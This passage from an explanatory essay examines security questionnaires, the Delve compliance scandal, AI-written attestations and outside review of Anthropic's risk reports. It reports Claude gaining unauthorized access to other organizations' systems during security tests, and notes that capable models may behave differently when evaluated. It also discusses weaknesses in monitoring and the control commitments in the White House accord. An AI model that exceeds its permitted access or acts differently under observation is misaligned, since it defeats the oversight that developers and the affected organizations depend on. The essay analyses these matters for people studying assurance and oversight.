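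The board minutes could support either side. DeepDelver published the default text from Delve's form, which reads like a generic agenda template, with gaps for the action items and the date of the next meeting. But the text was already in the field for the full minutes, so a client could add names and dates and have a record of a meeting that never took place. DeepDelver says the company did this.

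### Concessions and consequences

Delve's tone changed somewhat in early April, when Kaushik wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said that Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, halting all automation that touched audit workflows, and making it "unambiguously clear" that templates were only starting points. This amounts to admitting that such automation existed and that the templates' labels could have been clearer. Kaushik did not admit that Delve had fabricated evidence or that auditors had signed reports without testing anything.

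Kaushik also said that the whistleblower was an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen internal data and started a smear campaign. If so, readers should be wary of the whistleblower's selection of screenshots and anecdotes. But they have little reason to doubt the text of the reports, because Kaushik described the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own and didn't say that anyone had altered the drafts.

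Kaushik cited the questionnaire tool in Delve's defence, arguing that DeepDelver had dismissed Delve's AI while acknowledging that it automated 70% of a questionnaire. Both sides therefore accept that figure, but Kaushik didn't say in his statement whether the answers were true.

Delve offered clients free re-audits, free penetration tests and engagement letters from auditors to show to their own customers. A re-audit or penetration test would be much more useful to a buyer than an engagement letter, because it produces new information about the client's systems, while the letter shows only that the client has hired an auditor. If clients published the re-audits, outsiders could see how many of the original results a second auditor confirmed.

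Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and Kocalar wrote that "YC and Delve have parted ways", according to a news summary by the university site Observatorio Global UDLAP. Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment, then restored the main one. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several clients, including Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced moves to competitors. These decisions show how much the allegations damaged confidence in Delve, but investors and clients may leave a company in trouble without knowing whether the allegations are true.

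LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting applications to language models, also left Delve after malware compromised the open-source version of its product. It planned to obtain new certifications through Vanta, with an auditor it would choose itself, according to TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. The malware doesn't show that LiteLLM's earlier certifications were false, because companies with properly audited controls suffer attacks too. ComplianceHub refers to a class action that connects LiteLLM and Delve to a data breach at Mercor, a contractor to AI companies. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally liable, so more such claims could follow.

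Other clients had to explain themselves to their customers. Scape, a software company, published *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) within about a day of learning of the allegations. It said that Scape's security controls "exist and operate independently of Delve." That may well be true, because a worthless audit report doesn't prove that the controls are missing. But customers who had relied on the report now had to rely on Scape's word.

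### How much the AI contributed

DeepDelver's main complaint about Delve's AI is that there was very little of it. The post describes a set of forms with default text, which every client received and most could accept with a click. According to the post, the false statements came from these templates, the auditors made them credible, and the questionnaire tool passed them on to buyers. A person copying answers from the same policies would have given buyers the same false answers, but more slowly.

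The platform's chatbot, which gave advice on compliance tasks, came closer to detecting the problem. DeepDelver says the chatbot replied more than half the time that the evidence in the platform was insufficient, but the company still passed its audit.

A buyer's grading model might also have found some warning signs by comparing sections of a single report, without knowing anything else about the vendor. According to DeepDelver, the company's signed statement in the Type II reports from Delve's usual audit firm listed security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy as covered by the audit, but Section 4 described tests of security only. The odd result for cybersecurity insurance was also visible within a single report. It is not known whether any buyer's software made these comparisons.

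The identical results would have been harder to spot, because each report looks plausible alone. A statement like "No customers left during the period" is ordinary for a young company. The pattern is visible only to someone who compares many reports, which a buyer reviewing one vendor at a time never does. A large buyer or a public registry might hold enough reports to run the same text search that DeepDelver did.

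## Questionnaires about AI safety, answered by AI

Most of the facts in dispute at Delve's clients were simple, such as whether a company had paid for a penetration test. But questions about an AI system can be hard to answer truthfully, even for a vendor that tries.

Suppose Larkfield adds a chatbot to its payroll software to answer questions from its customers' employees about their payslips. The chatbot runs on a language model rented from a large AI developer. The next buyer sends an AI risk questionnaire along with the usual security one, and Larkfield's answering tool drafts replies to both. If the tool and the chatbot run on the same model, the model is answering questions about its own safety.

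### Forms and certificates for AI

Buyers who want a standard form can use the AI-CAIQ, the Cloud Security Alliance's version of the CAIQ for AI services. Version 1.1 came out in June 2026 and has 320 questions, according to *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the audit firm Linford & Co. The questions follow the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The SIG now has questions on AI too.

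The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) pairs controls with questions and classifies them by stage of the AI's life, such as development or deployment, and by type of asset, such as data or models. It also has a section where vendors justify their answers and provide evidence. A buyer will probably learn more from that section than from the answers, because the form is essentially a list of yes-or-no questions. The alliance describes it that way in its registry entry for *AI Hub* (2025), an AI product for insurers whose vendor published a self-assessment in November 2025.

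The Cloud Security Alliance opened STAR for AI, its registry for AI services, in October 2025 and announced both levels at once (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). As in the alliance's older registry, Level 1 is a self-assessment with an optional Valid-AI-ted badge. Level 2 originally required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (Cloud Security Alliance, *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*). The alliance now also offers a route for companies that have only an ISO 27001 certificate.

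ISO 42001, published in 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organization uses to manage its AI. Accredited bodies certify companies against it, much as they do for ISO 27001. The alliance says the certificate "demonstrates the management system exists". Larkfield could set a lax limit on its chatbot's error rate, document the limit, monitor it as promised and still be certified. The buyer would learn that somebody is responsible for monitoring the chatbot, but not how often it is wrong.

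The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to assess the system's compliance before putting it on the EU market (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does this without an outside body. *AIReg-Bench*, the 2025 paper by Marino and colleagues, cites estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 per system for the assessment. A payslip chatbot probably falls outside the list, but a tool that ranks job applicants would be on it.

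The Act's duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, note that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026 with new deadlines. The European Commission had proposed delaying the duties until December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An answering tool that works from a compliance memo written in 2025 will still give the old date.

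### What a true answer would take

The alliance gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as an example of an AI-CAIQ question. A yes is true only if someone at Larkfield has reviewed the policies each year, and dated records of the reviews would show whether that happened. An answering model handles this kind of question well. But the question covers only the policies, so Larkfield could truthfully answer yes without ever having audited the chatbot.

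The alliance also gives "Implement model integrity checks" as an example of a control. One way to do this is to compute a fingerprint of the model's files when the company approves them and later compare it with the fingerprint of the files that are running. If anyone has changed or swapped the model, the fingerprints differ. Larkfield can't make the comparison because the files sit on the developer's servers. Its honest answer would be "We can't check this, but the developer tells us that it does," which doesn't fit a dropdown with only yes, no and not applicable.

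Questions about the chatbot's behaviour are the hardest to answer. A buyer might ask whether it can reveal one employee's salary to another. Larkfield's IT staff can inspect a laptop and see that encryption is on, but the chatbot has no setting they can check for this, so they have to ask it many questions and count the failures.

### Safety as a failure rate

Suppose Larkfield puts 1,000 trick questions to the chatbot, and it never reveals a salary. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

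$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If Larkfield finds no leaks in 1,000 tests, the chatbot's true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Over a million such questions in a year, that would be as many as 3,000 leaks. "Yes, we tested for this and found no leaks" would be true, but the buyer also needs the number of tests. The calculation also assumes that the trick questions are as hard as the ones people will really ask, and Larkfield could pick easy ones without realizing it.

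*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to find harmful conversations. After each reply, Claude, the company's model, receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation it has just had. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

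The answer "Yes, we monitor for misuse" leaves out these useful numbers. If 1,000 out of a million conversations are harmful, then at the published rates the method would flag 780 of the harmful ones, miss 220, and flag 9,990 harmless ones. The 78% detection rate is measured against another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both of them miss doesn't count as a miss.

The most capable models may also recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations and warns that such "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. Checking whether a laptop's disk is encrypted doesn't raise this problem, because the laptop doesn't behave differently during an audit.

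### Changes between reviews

Larkfield's chatbot is more likely to change after an audit than laptop encryption, which usually stays on. The model behind the chatbot can change whenever its developer releases an update, and Larkfield can change the chatbot's instructions or connect it to new data at any time. Last month's test results may then describe a version no longer in use.

Anthropic's August report covers the period up to July 15, 2026. By then the company had an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and it had not run its full set of pre-deployment tests on it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

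The standard can change along with the model. Anthropic's risk threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. As The Next Web points out, Anthropic says that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The answer "Our model is below the threshold" therefore means something different in August than in February, but a buyer who compares the two answers would see no change.

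### Answers borrowed from the model's developer

Larkfield knows little about how the developer trained the model or what protections surround it. When a buyer asks about either, Larkfield's answering tool can only repeat what the developer has published.

The forms let Larkfield mark a control as the developer's responsibility. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* classifies its controls by who owns them, and the security company Tripwire describes a shared-responsibility model in which each role in the AI supply chain has its own obligations. But if an answering tool finds the developer's safety documentation in Larkfield's library, it may write "Our AI blocks harmful requests", and the buyer would then think Larkfield had checked a claim that it had only repeated.

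Repeated claims also go out of date without anyone noticing. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that its models posed through chemical and biological weapons as "very low". In August, it reported that safety filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, and it corrected the February rating to "low". If a vendor had faithfully copied the original rating from the official source into its answer library in March, its tool would keep giving the outdated rating unless somebody at the vendor read the August report.

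A company that modifies a licensed model may take on duties of its own. One question in Virgolin and colleagues' test involves a contractor that runs a region's gas supply. The contractor licenses an AI system, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on local data and puts its own brand on it. The question asks which parts of the AI Act the contractor should read and whether a fundamental rights impact assessment applies. The assessment doesn't apply, but a good answer must point to the article that determines whether the contractor now counts as the system's provider and so has to meet a provider's obligations. To answer truthfully, someone has to know what the contractor did to the system, and the original vendor's documents won't contain that information.

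### Asking the model about itself

Instead of sending a questionnaire, a buyer could ask Larkfield's chatbot whether it is safe. The chatbot would answer from its training data, its instructions and the conversation so far, which may not accurately describe the system it runs in.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. If a questionnaire had asked Claude during a test whether it was isolated from the internet, answering yes would have been consistent with its instructions but false.

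The missing weapons filters are a similar case. A flag intended for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging. A model in one of those conversations would have had no obvious way to notice that either was off. The tool in SecurityPal's test made a more basic mistake of the same kind when it denied that its service contained any AI.

The self-assessment method that Zhang and colleagues describe works better because Claude only has to judge a conversation it can read in full. Filters, logs and network connections are outside the conversation, so somebody has to inspect them to answer questions about them.

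### How well models judge compliance with the AI Act

A regulator or a buyer might also use a model to assess a vendor's AI documentation. Marino and colleagues tested this with 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to generate the excerpts because real documentation is rarely public. The model first described systems for eight uses, such as exam proctoring and credit scoring. It then wrote a plan for whether and how each system would breach one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it wrote each excerpt from the viewpoint of a provider trying to show compliance. The researchers steered one third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

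Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, all specializing in regulation, labelled the excerpts. Three of them rated each excerpt for the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated the excerpts' plausibility, with a median of 4 out of 5.

Ten models then did the same task. Marino and colleagues compared each model's rating with the median of the three human ratings, using a version of Cohen's kappa in which a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

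| Model | Weighted kappa | Average difference from the experts | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 0.458 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 0.450 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 | 0.600 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.492 | 0.592 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.108 | 0.625 |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 | 0.658 |
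| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.258 | 0.692 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 0.775 |

A positive number in the third column means the model was more lenient than the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, came within one point of the experts on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. The most lenient model, o3 mini, rated compliance above the experts' median on 54% of excerpts and below it on fewer than 2%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", it became less lenient but scored worse on every other measure.

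These results are more favourable to model graders than those of Pinto and colleagues, whose five models all rated a company's risk lower than people did. The scale may partly explain the difference, because here every rater estimated the same defined quantity, the probability of compliance.

The experts are an imperfect benchmark because they sometimes disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Marino and colleagues call that too low for strong conclusions. One of the six experts rated strictly and another leniently, and without those two, alpha would have been 0.786. On one excerpt about credit scoring, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5.

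For questionnaires, a more important limit of the benchmark is that each breach was in the text. GPT-4.1 mini planned each breach and then wrote documentation that was supposed to reflect it, so a careful reader could find it. A real provider that never tested its system for bias might submit documentation of a thorough bias test, and the benchmark includes no such case. Marino and colleagues mention that developers could tailor their documentation to get a favourable verdict from a model.

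All ten models came out in 2025 or earlier. Virgolin and colleagues tested newer systems in the summer of 2026, but on a different task, answering 110 questions about what the Act requires. They compared five specialist assistants with three general-purpose systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with web search. A model marked each answer against criteria that experts had written. In the hard version, a simulated user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations, and only the reply counted.

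Only two of the five specialist assistants consistently beat the general ones. The organizers had contacted about 50 companies, labs and individuals, and those with weak products had good reason not to take part, so the typical specialist tool may do worse than those tested. The test used the law as it stood on May 1, 2026, so an assistant that looked up the new deadlines in August could have lost marks for giving them.

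### When Claude reviewed Anthropic's risk report

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, write long reports on the risks of their own systems. These reports are attestations too, and models now help produce them. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims that their developers didn't intend, is low. The argument is a chain of claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The report also includes Claude's review of that argument.

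The Next Web gives the details. Anthropic let Mythos 5 search the company's code, its documents and its employees' Slack messages. It then asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything that the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 first acknowledged a conflict of interest ("I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models") and called the draft candid and largely faithful. It then made three criticisms:

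- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some of the company's tests had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, although it could have published a more abstract version.

Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time, but it released the report anyway. The review also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had argued over whether to raise the risk rating.

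Mythos 5 found the omissions because it could read what employees had written to each other as well as the draft. A buyer's grading model does not have that access, so it could not have written this review, however capable it was. The equivalent at Larkfield would be a model that reads the internal chat and finds the farewell message from the engineer who was arranging the penetration test.

Even with access to Slack, the reviewer has a conflict of interest. That part of the report is mainly about whether Claude models have harmful tendencies that Anthropic has failed to detect. If they do, a Claude model's opinion deserves little trust, and a Claude model without such tendencies might still share blind spots with the models it reviews. Anthropic also chose the reviewer, the question and the sources. The review is therefore weak evidence on whether the models are safe, though it is good evidence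 on whether the draft matched the company's records.

Anthropic also used Claude to investigate failures. After discovering the missing weapons filters, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message that people had sent during the period, out of about 133 million exchanges. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and safety testing accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Employees read the 62, plus 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web's account does not mention anyone checking a sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 had not flagged, which would have shown how much it missed.

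The search for the cybersecurity incidents shows why such a sample matters. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and found three incidents. The search had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these included a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap in August because they were gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no further incidents as serious.

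### What METR agreed with

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

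A company can honestly attest that a model is low-risk because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, but this reason will weaken as models improve, and the next model may be capable enough. If a questionnaire records only "low", a buyer can't tell whether the risk is low because the safeguards work or because the model is limited, and those two reasons would lead to quite different conclusions about next year's risk.

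Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict, but anyone who read only the public version, including a buyer's grading model, would have rated the monitoring too highly. Mythos 5, which had also seen information that wasn't public, made a similar criticism of the report.

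METR's review was fairly light and used only the internal report, so METR did not test the models or inspect the monitoring for it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR made minor edits after feedback from Anthropic, but says that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, was more thorough and drew on extensive non-public data and a private version of the report, both supplied by Anthropic. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research, but thought that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In both reviews, METR accepted the headline rating but disagreed about an underlying point that a yes-or-no form would not have asked about.

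Outside review can also change the document being reviewed. METR reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report, then published a second version of its review to cover revisions it expected Anthropic to make (METR, 2026).

### Auditors under the White House accord

More companies may soon have outside reviewers. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan that centres on independent audits and internal controls and keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation.

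The companies agreed on dates in December. By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By the same day, they are to announce how they will introduce controls to keep models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways", as Claude did in the four cybersecurity incidents. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by then.

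METR's reviews suggest that an auditor who can examine a developer's models, logs and internal discussions could find far more than any reader of its public reports. How much the accord's auditors will find depends on their access and on what they may publish. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have a date for hiring the auditors, who have no date for finishing their work. On January 1, a vendor that builds on one of these companies' models could truthfully write in a questionnaire that the developer has hired an external safety auditor, even if the auditor has not yet looked at a model.

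## What buyers and sellers gain, and who is liable for a false answer

An answer like that could help a vendor close a sale long before the auditor reports anything. Most people who handle a questionnaire benefit when the answers are "yes" and the deal moves quickly, and few gain anything by discovering that a yes is false.

### Who gains from a quick yes

Larkfield's salespeople earn their commission when the buyer signs, and an honest "No" in row 87 could delay the contract or lose it. The security staff have a reason to answer honestly, because they would have to deal with a break-in. But an honest "No" also commits them to arranging a penetration test, and filling out the form takes time from their other work.

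The buyer's reviewer wants a complete file, and a "No" means a follow-up call, a deadline for the fix and perhaps an argument with the department that wants the software. A reviewer who delays a popular purchase gets blamed immediately, but if a breach later exposes a false "Yes", the reviewer can point out that Larkfield gave the wrong answer.

Companies that sell answering tools make money by saving customers time. A customer can see within a day how many hours a tool saves, but may never learn that it wrote a false "yes". A tool that left more blanks would probably lose a product trial to a less careful rival. Jeff Brown, an adviser at the security research firm IANS, made a similar point about the Delve case. He argued that if hundreds of companies accepted pre-filled evidence without questioning it, the market must value speed more than working controls.

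The employees of Larkfield's customers have the most to lose, because Larkfield's system stores their salary and bank details. They didn't choose Larkfield and will never see the form.

Vendors and buyers have reasons to care whether the answers are true. Larkfield wants its customers to renew, and a serious breach could ruin it. But the sale is immediate, while a breach may never happen, or may happen after everyone who approved the answer has changed jobs.

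### When a good answer was expensive

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how a costly action can reveal something that a cheap statement can't. His example was education, which can help employers identify able workers if able people find it easier to get a degree. The same reasoning applies to a detailed questionnaire answer. Let *b* be the extra profit that a vendor expects from looking careful, and let *c* be the cost of writing the answer. The answer separates careful vendors from careless ones if

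$$c_{\text{careful}} < b < c_{\text{careless}}$$

Suppose looking careful is worth $5,000 to a vendor. A careful vendor can write a detailed answer for $1,000 because it has the records, while a careless vendor would need $12,000 to do the missing work or invent a consistent story. Only the careful vendor gains by writing the detailed answer, so the detail is evidence to the buyer that the vendor is careful.

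An answering model might cut each vendor's cost to $10. Both would then send detailed answers, and the buyer could no longer tell the two vendors apart. The buyer may respond with a form three times as long, but that would raise each vendor's cost only to $30. The extra work would fall mainly on vendors that still write their answers by hand, including some careful ones.

A plain "Yes" never distinguished careful vendors from careless ones, because both could type it just as easily. Only the details could do that, and buyers who treated a returned form as a pass didn't read them. Questionnaires may therefore have had less information to lose than documents that people read closely.

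### Evidence from a job site

The best measurements of this effect come from the market for freelance programmers. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers apply for small coding jobs with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

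Before language models became common, employers valued tailored proposals. An increase of one standard deviation in tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

Once workers had language models, employers became much less willing to pay for tailored proposals, and tailoring stopped predicting whether a hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, those that took more effort tended to be less tailored.

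Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Pagan and colleagues cite the 19% figure as the drop in hiring of high-ability workers. Neither change was observed on the site.

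More capable workers tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage once price mattered more. Other visible information, such as a worker's reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. A vendor with good security also has higher costs because it pays for tests and staff, and it could lose to a cheaper competitor if buyers can't tell that its security is better.

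Employers in the simulation lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. A buyer that chooses a cheaper, less secure vendor could also be satisfied with the bargain, but the people whose data leaked would bear part of the harm.

The comparison has limits. A company that buys payroll software can also consult audit reports, security ratings and other customers, and the contract may last for years. Buyers tend to use questionnaires to rule vendors out, while employers on Freelancer.com compare proposals to choose a winner. Tailoring in proposals also used to be quite informative about ability, with an estimated correlation of 0.55 between the two. The 2018 complaints about questionnaires suggest that answers written by people were much less informative.

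### The case for cheap answers

The opposing view is that much of the old effort was wasted. Giles estimates that a vendor receiving 20 forms a month spends 100 to 300 hours on them. A large vendor has a team for this, but at a ten-person start-up the work may fall to the engineer who should be arranging the penetration test.

Forms that took a lot of work to fill out also favoured vendors that wrote well, whether or not they were secure. A small company with encrypted laptops and a poor writer could look worse than a large one with a polished answer library. Language models remove that disadvantage. Even in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the total loss to workers and employers was only about 1%, partly because nobody had to spend time writing proposals any more.

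The time saved is a strong argument for automating true answers, since typing "Yes, we encrypt all laptops" on yet another questionnaire doesn't make anyone safer. Security could improve if the company spends those hours on it, but the company could also just send out more questionnaires.

A legal penalty could make false answers more expensive than true ones, because a vendor that tells the truth doesn't have to pay it. Using language models to make answers easier to write doesn't have that effect.

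### When the government is the customer

In the United States, companies that take federal money can be liable under the False Claims Act, which was passed during the Civil War to deal with fraudulent contractors. It covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or uses a false statement to get one paid. "Knowingly" includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. A company that loses can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim.

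The Justice Department began using the Act against contractors with poor cybersecurity in 2022, according to Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*. Private citizens can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any settlement. Four settlements from 2026 give an idea of the amounts:

| Company | Settlement | Period of alleged violations | Whistleblower's share |
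|---|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million | 2018–2024 | $2.35 million (18%) |
| Johnson Controls and two subsidiaries | $5 million | January 2018–August 2025 | $850,000 (17%) |
| Honeywell Aerospace | $2,042,518 | April 2020–December 2023 | $375,823 (18%) |
| LOGZONE | $507,144 | May 2021–March 2025 | None reported |

ILC, owned by the manufacturer Ingersoll Rand, had contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. According to Starks, the government alleged that ILC stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards and didn't write the required security plan for each of its systems. Constantine, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, calls the settlement the largest reported in a series of cybersecurity cases over the past two years (Smoak, 2026, *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M to Settle Whistleblower-Originated*).

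Johnson Controls, which supplied heating, ventilation and other building services to NASA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Justice, agreed to pay $5 million to resolve allegations about its cybersecurity, according to AiSeek's automated summary of the Justice Department's announcement, *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026). The Japanese version of the summary adds that the company allegedly knew too little about its own information systems to control who had access to protected data. A company in that position can truthfully answer a security questionnaire only by saying that it doesn't know, and a tool that drew its answers from the company's policies would hide the problem.

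The Honeywell case concerned a single network, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026). The whistleblower was a former employee, as in the ILC and Johnson Controls cases. ILC's whistleblower was Philip Root, its former director of cybersecurity. Insiders like Root are among the few people who can tell that a statement about a control is false. If software writes the answers and a salesperson sends them, fewer insiders will see what the company has claimed. But the software may keep a better record of each answer, which would help later investigators.

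These settlements resolve allegations, so they don't establish that any of the companies broke the law. Ingersoll Rand said that it settled without admitting liability, that it learned of the matter only after buying ILC Dover in June 2024, and that the company was compliant by that October.

Liability can spread beyond the company that made the statement. Raytheon and Nightwing agreed in 2025 to pay $8.4 million over alleged failures between 2015 and 2021, although Nightwing did not buy the business from Raytheon's parent until 2024, according to the Justice Department. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, advises companies to investigate this kind of exposure before they buy a contractor. A company that acquires a vendor also acquires its library of questionnaire answers, including any false ones. The private-equity firm Gallant Capital Partners also settled alongside the contractor Aero Turbine,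 according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims With PE Firm and Government Contractors*.

Small suppliers can also face claims. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machine shop, agreed to pay $421,234 over weak protection for drawings of parts it made for defence contractors. The Justice Department alleged that the company caused false claims to reach the government (*Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234 to Resolve Alleged False*). A vendor may therefore be at risk even if its own customer is a private company.

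The 2026 settlements in the table total about $20.5 million. Recoveries of all kinds under the Act came to $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Mayer Brown, so cybersecurity is still a small part of its use. Most cybersecurity cases have involved defence contractors, though Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under the False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) mentions a large one in health care.

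### Contractors that graded themselves

Most of these cases concern failures to meet a contract's requirements. The closest government equivalent to a vendor questionnaire is the score that defence contractors give themselves on NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 requirements for protecting sensitive government information. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, so the score can fall as low as −203. The contractor then reports its score to a Pentagon database.

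In March 2025 the contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million over allegations that included reporting a false score, according to Mayer Brown. It had reported a score of 104. An outside consultant later told the company that the correct score was −142, but it waited almost a year to correct the database. The consultant's finding was important evidence because it showed that the company knew the score was wrong during that time.

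Government assessors gave LOGZONE, a defence contractor in Alabama, a score of −170 for its controls, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. LOGZONE lost 280 of the 313 points a contractor can lose. The announcement doesn't give the score LOGZONE had reported for itself, so it isn't clear how far the two differed. In *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny of* (2026), the law firm Sidley still took the case as a sign that the government is examining self-assessments more closely. Law firms that defend contractors benefit when contractors worry about such scrutiny, but the assessors' score supports Sidley's reading.

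The Pentagon is now replacing many self-scores with outside assessments under a program called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. It has three levels:

- **Level 1** covers basic safeguards. Contractors assess themselves every year.
- **Level 2** covers the 110 requirements. Some contractors may still assess themselves, but others need an accredited outside assessor every three years.
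- **Level 3** adds further requirements for the most sensitive work, and government assessors check them.

The Pentagon began adding CMMC requirements to contracts on November 10, 2025, mostly requiring self-assessments. Under the schedule it set that year, Level 2 assessments by outside assessors become a regular condition of contracts from November 10, 2026, and the program applies in full from November 2028.

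Level 2 assessors read documents, interview staff and test controls. An assessor who asked Larkfield's engineers about the last penetration test would probably learn that there had been none. The contractor still chooses and pays the assessor, as a company does for a SOC 2 report, so the result depends partly on how well the accreditation body supervises assessors.

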